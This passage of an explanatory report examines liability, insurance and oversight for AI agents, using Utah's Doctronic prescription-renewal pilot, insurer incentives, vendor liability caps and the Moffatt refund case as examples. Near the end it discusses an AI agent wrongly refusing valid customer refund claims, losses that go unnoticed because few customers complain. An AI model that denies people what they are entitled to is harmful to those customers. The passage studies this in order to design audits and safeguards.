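The 91% figure is well below the 99.2% agreement on treatment plans that Doctronic had reported from its own study of 500 urgent-care cases. It would also miss the target of more than 98% agreement that Legion, a company in a similar Utah pilot for psychiatric drugs, must meet in its first phase (Utah Department of Commerce). However, a disagreement is not necessarily a dangerous error. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the reviewers were Doctronic's own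 physicians and that the sample was small. The state has begun an independent review.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, arguing in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal. That is a good answer for phase 1, but it will not apply once the system sends renewals to pharmacies by itself.

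The agreement leaves patients free to sue, and Doctronic must protect the state's AI office and licensing division from claims. The state's FAQ says companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either self-insure or carry malpractice insurance that covers AI. Doctronic has bought a policy that explicitly covers its system, according to Medical Economics (2026). Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, so a $1 million award would equal the fees from 250,000 renewals. A young company that chose to self-insure might be unable to pay it.

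The physician's position is less clear. The FAQ says that a licensed physician's name is on every prescription and that licensing standards are "untouched". But in the agreement, the state promises not to enforce several of those standards against a physician who is only the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. The patient could still sue, but the physician would have less reason to fear losing a licence. Michelle Mello of Stanford, whom TechTarget cites, also found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries.

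Utah's treatment of escalation is a better model for other buyers. The state says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating fewer cases, whereas a fee per resolved case rewards a company for doing so.

### Do transferred losses weaken safeguards?

Someone who no longer bears a loss has less reason to prevent it, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. Suppose an insurer covered the retailer's $20,000 overpayments in full for a fixed premium. The $200 refund cap would still cost the retailer $840 a month in extra clerks' time, but the savings would go to the insurer. A retailer that considered only its own costs would remove the cap.

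Insurers have ways to prevent this. With a $10,000 deductible, the retailer would still lose $10,000 each time, so the cap would pay for itself. An insurer could also charge more to cover an agent without a cap, or refuse to cover it. The startup Harbor plans to monitor a company's agents, block bad calls and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance, because an insurer, unlike an auditor chosen by the developer, risks its own capital on its assessment.

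Liability caps are harder to defend on these grounds, because they can protect the company best able to fix a fault. Suppose a bug in a vendor's agent costs each of 100 customers $5,000, and the vendor could fix it for $50,000. The fix would save the customers $500,000 in total. But if the contracts exclude such losses, the fix saves the vendor nothing, except perhaps its reputation, and no single customer would pay $50,000 to avoid a $5,000 loss. Caps are still useful, because few vendors could sell a $1 service with unlimited liability. A buyer can accept a cap and still ask for a higher one for faults that only the vendor can correct.

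Insurance for agents is too new for claims records to show whether insured companies make fewer mistakes. Insurance probably encourages better safeguards when the insurer inspects the agent, rewards specific limits on what the agent can do, and makes the company pay part of each loss. A fixed premium based on a questionnaire would do little to encourage them.

Losses that customers never claim create no such incentive. Moffatt first applied for his refund in November 2022, represented himself, and 15 months later won C$812.02. Few people would do the same for a $60 lamp, so a retailer that waits for complaints will underestimate what its agent's wrong refusals cost. It can find these refusals by including rejected claims in its random audits, and pay the affected customers without being asked.
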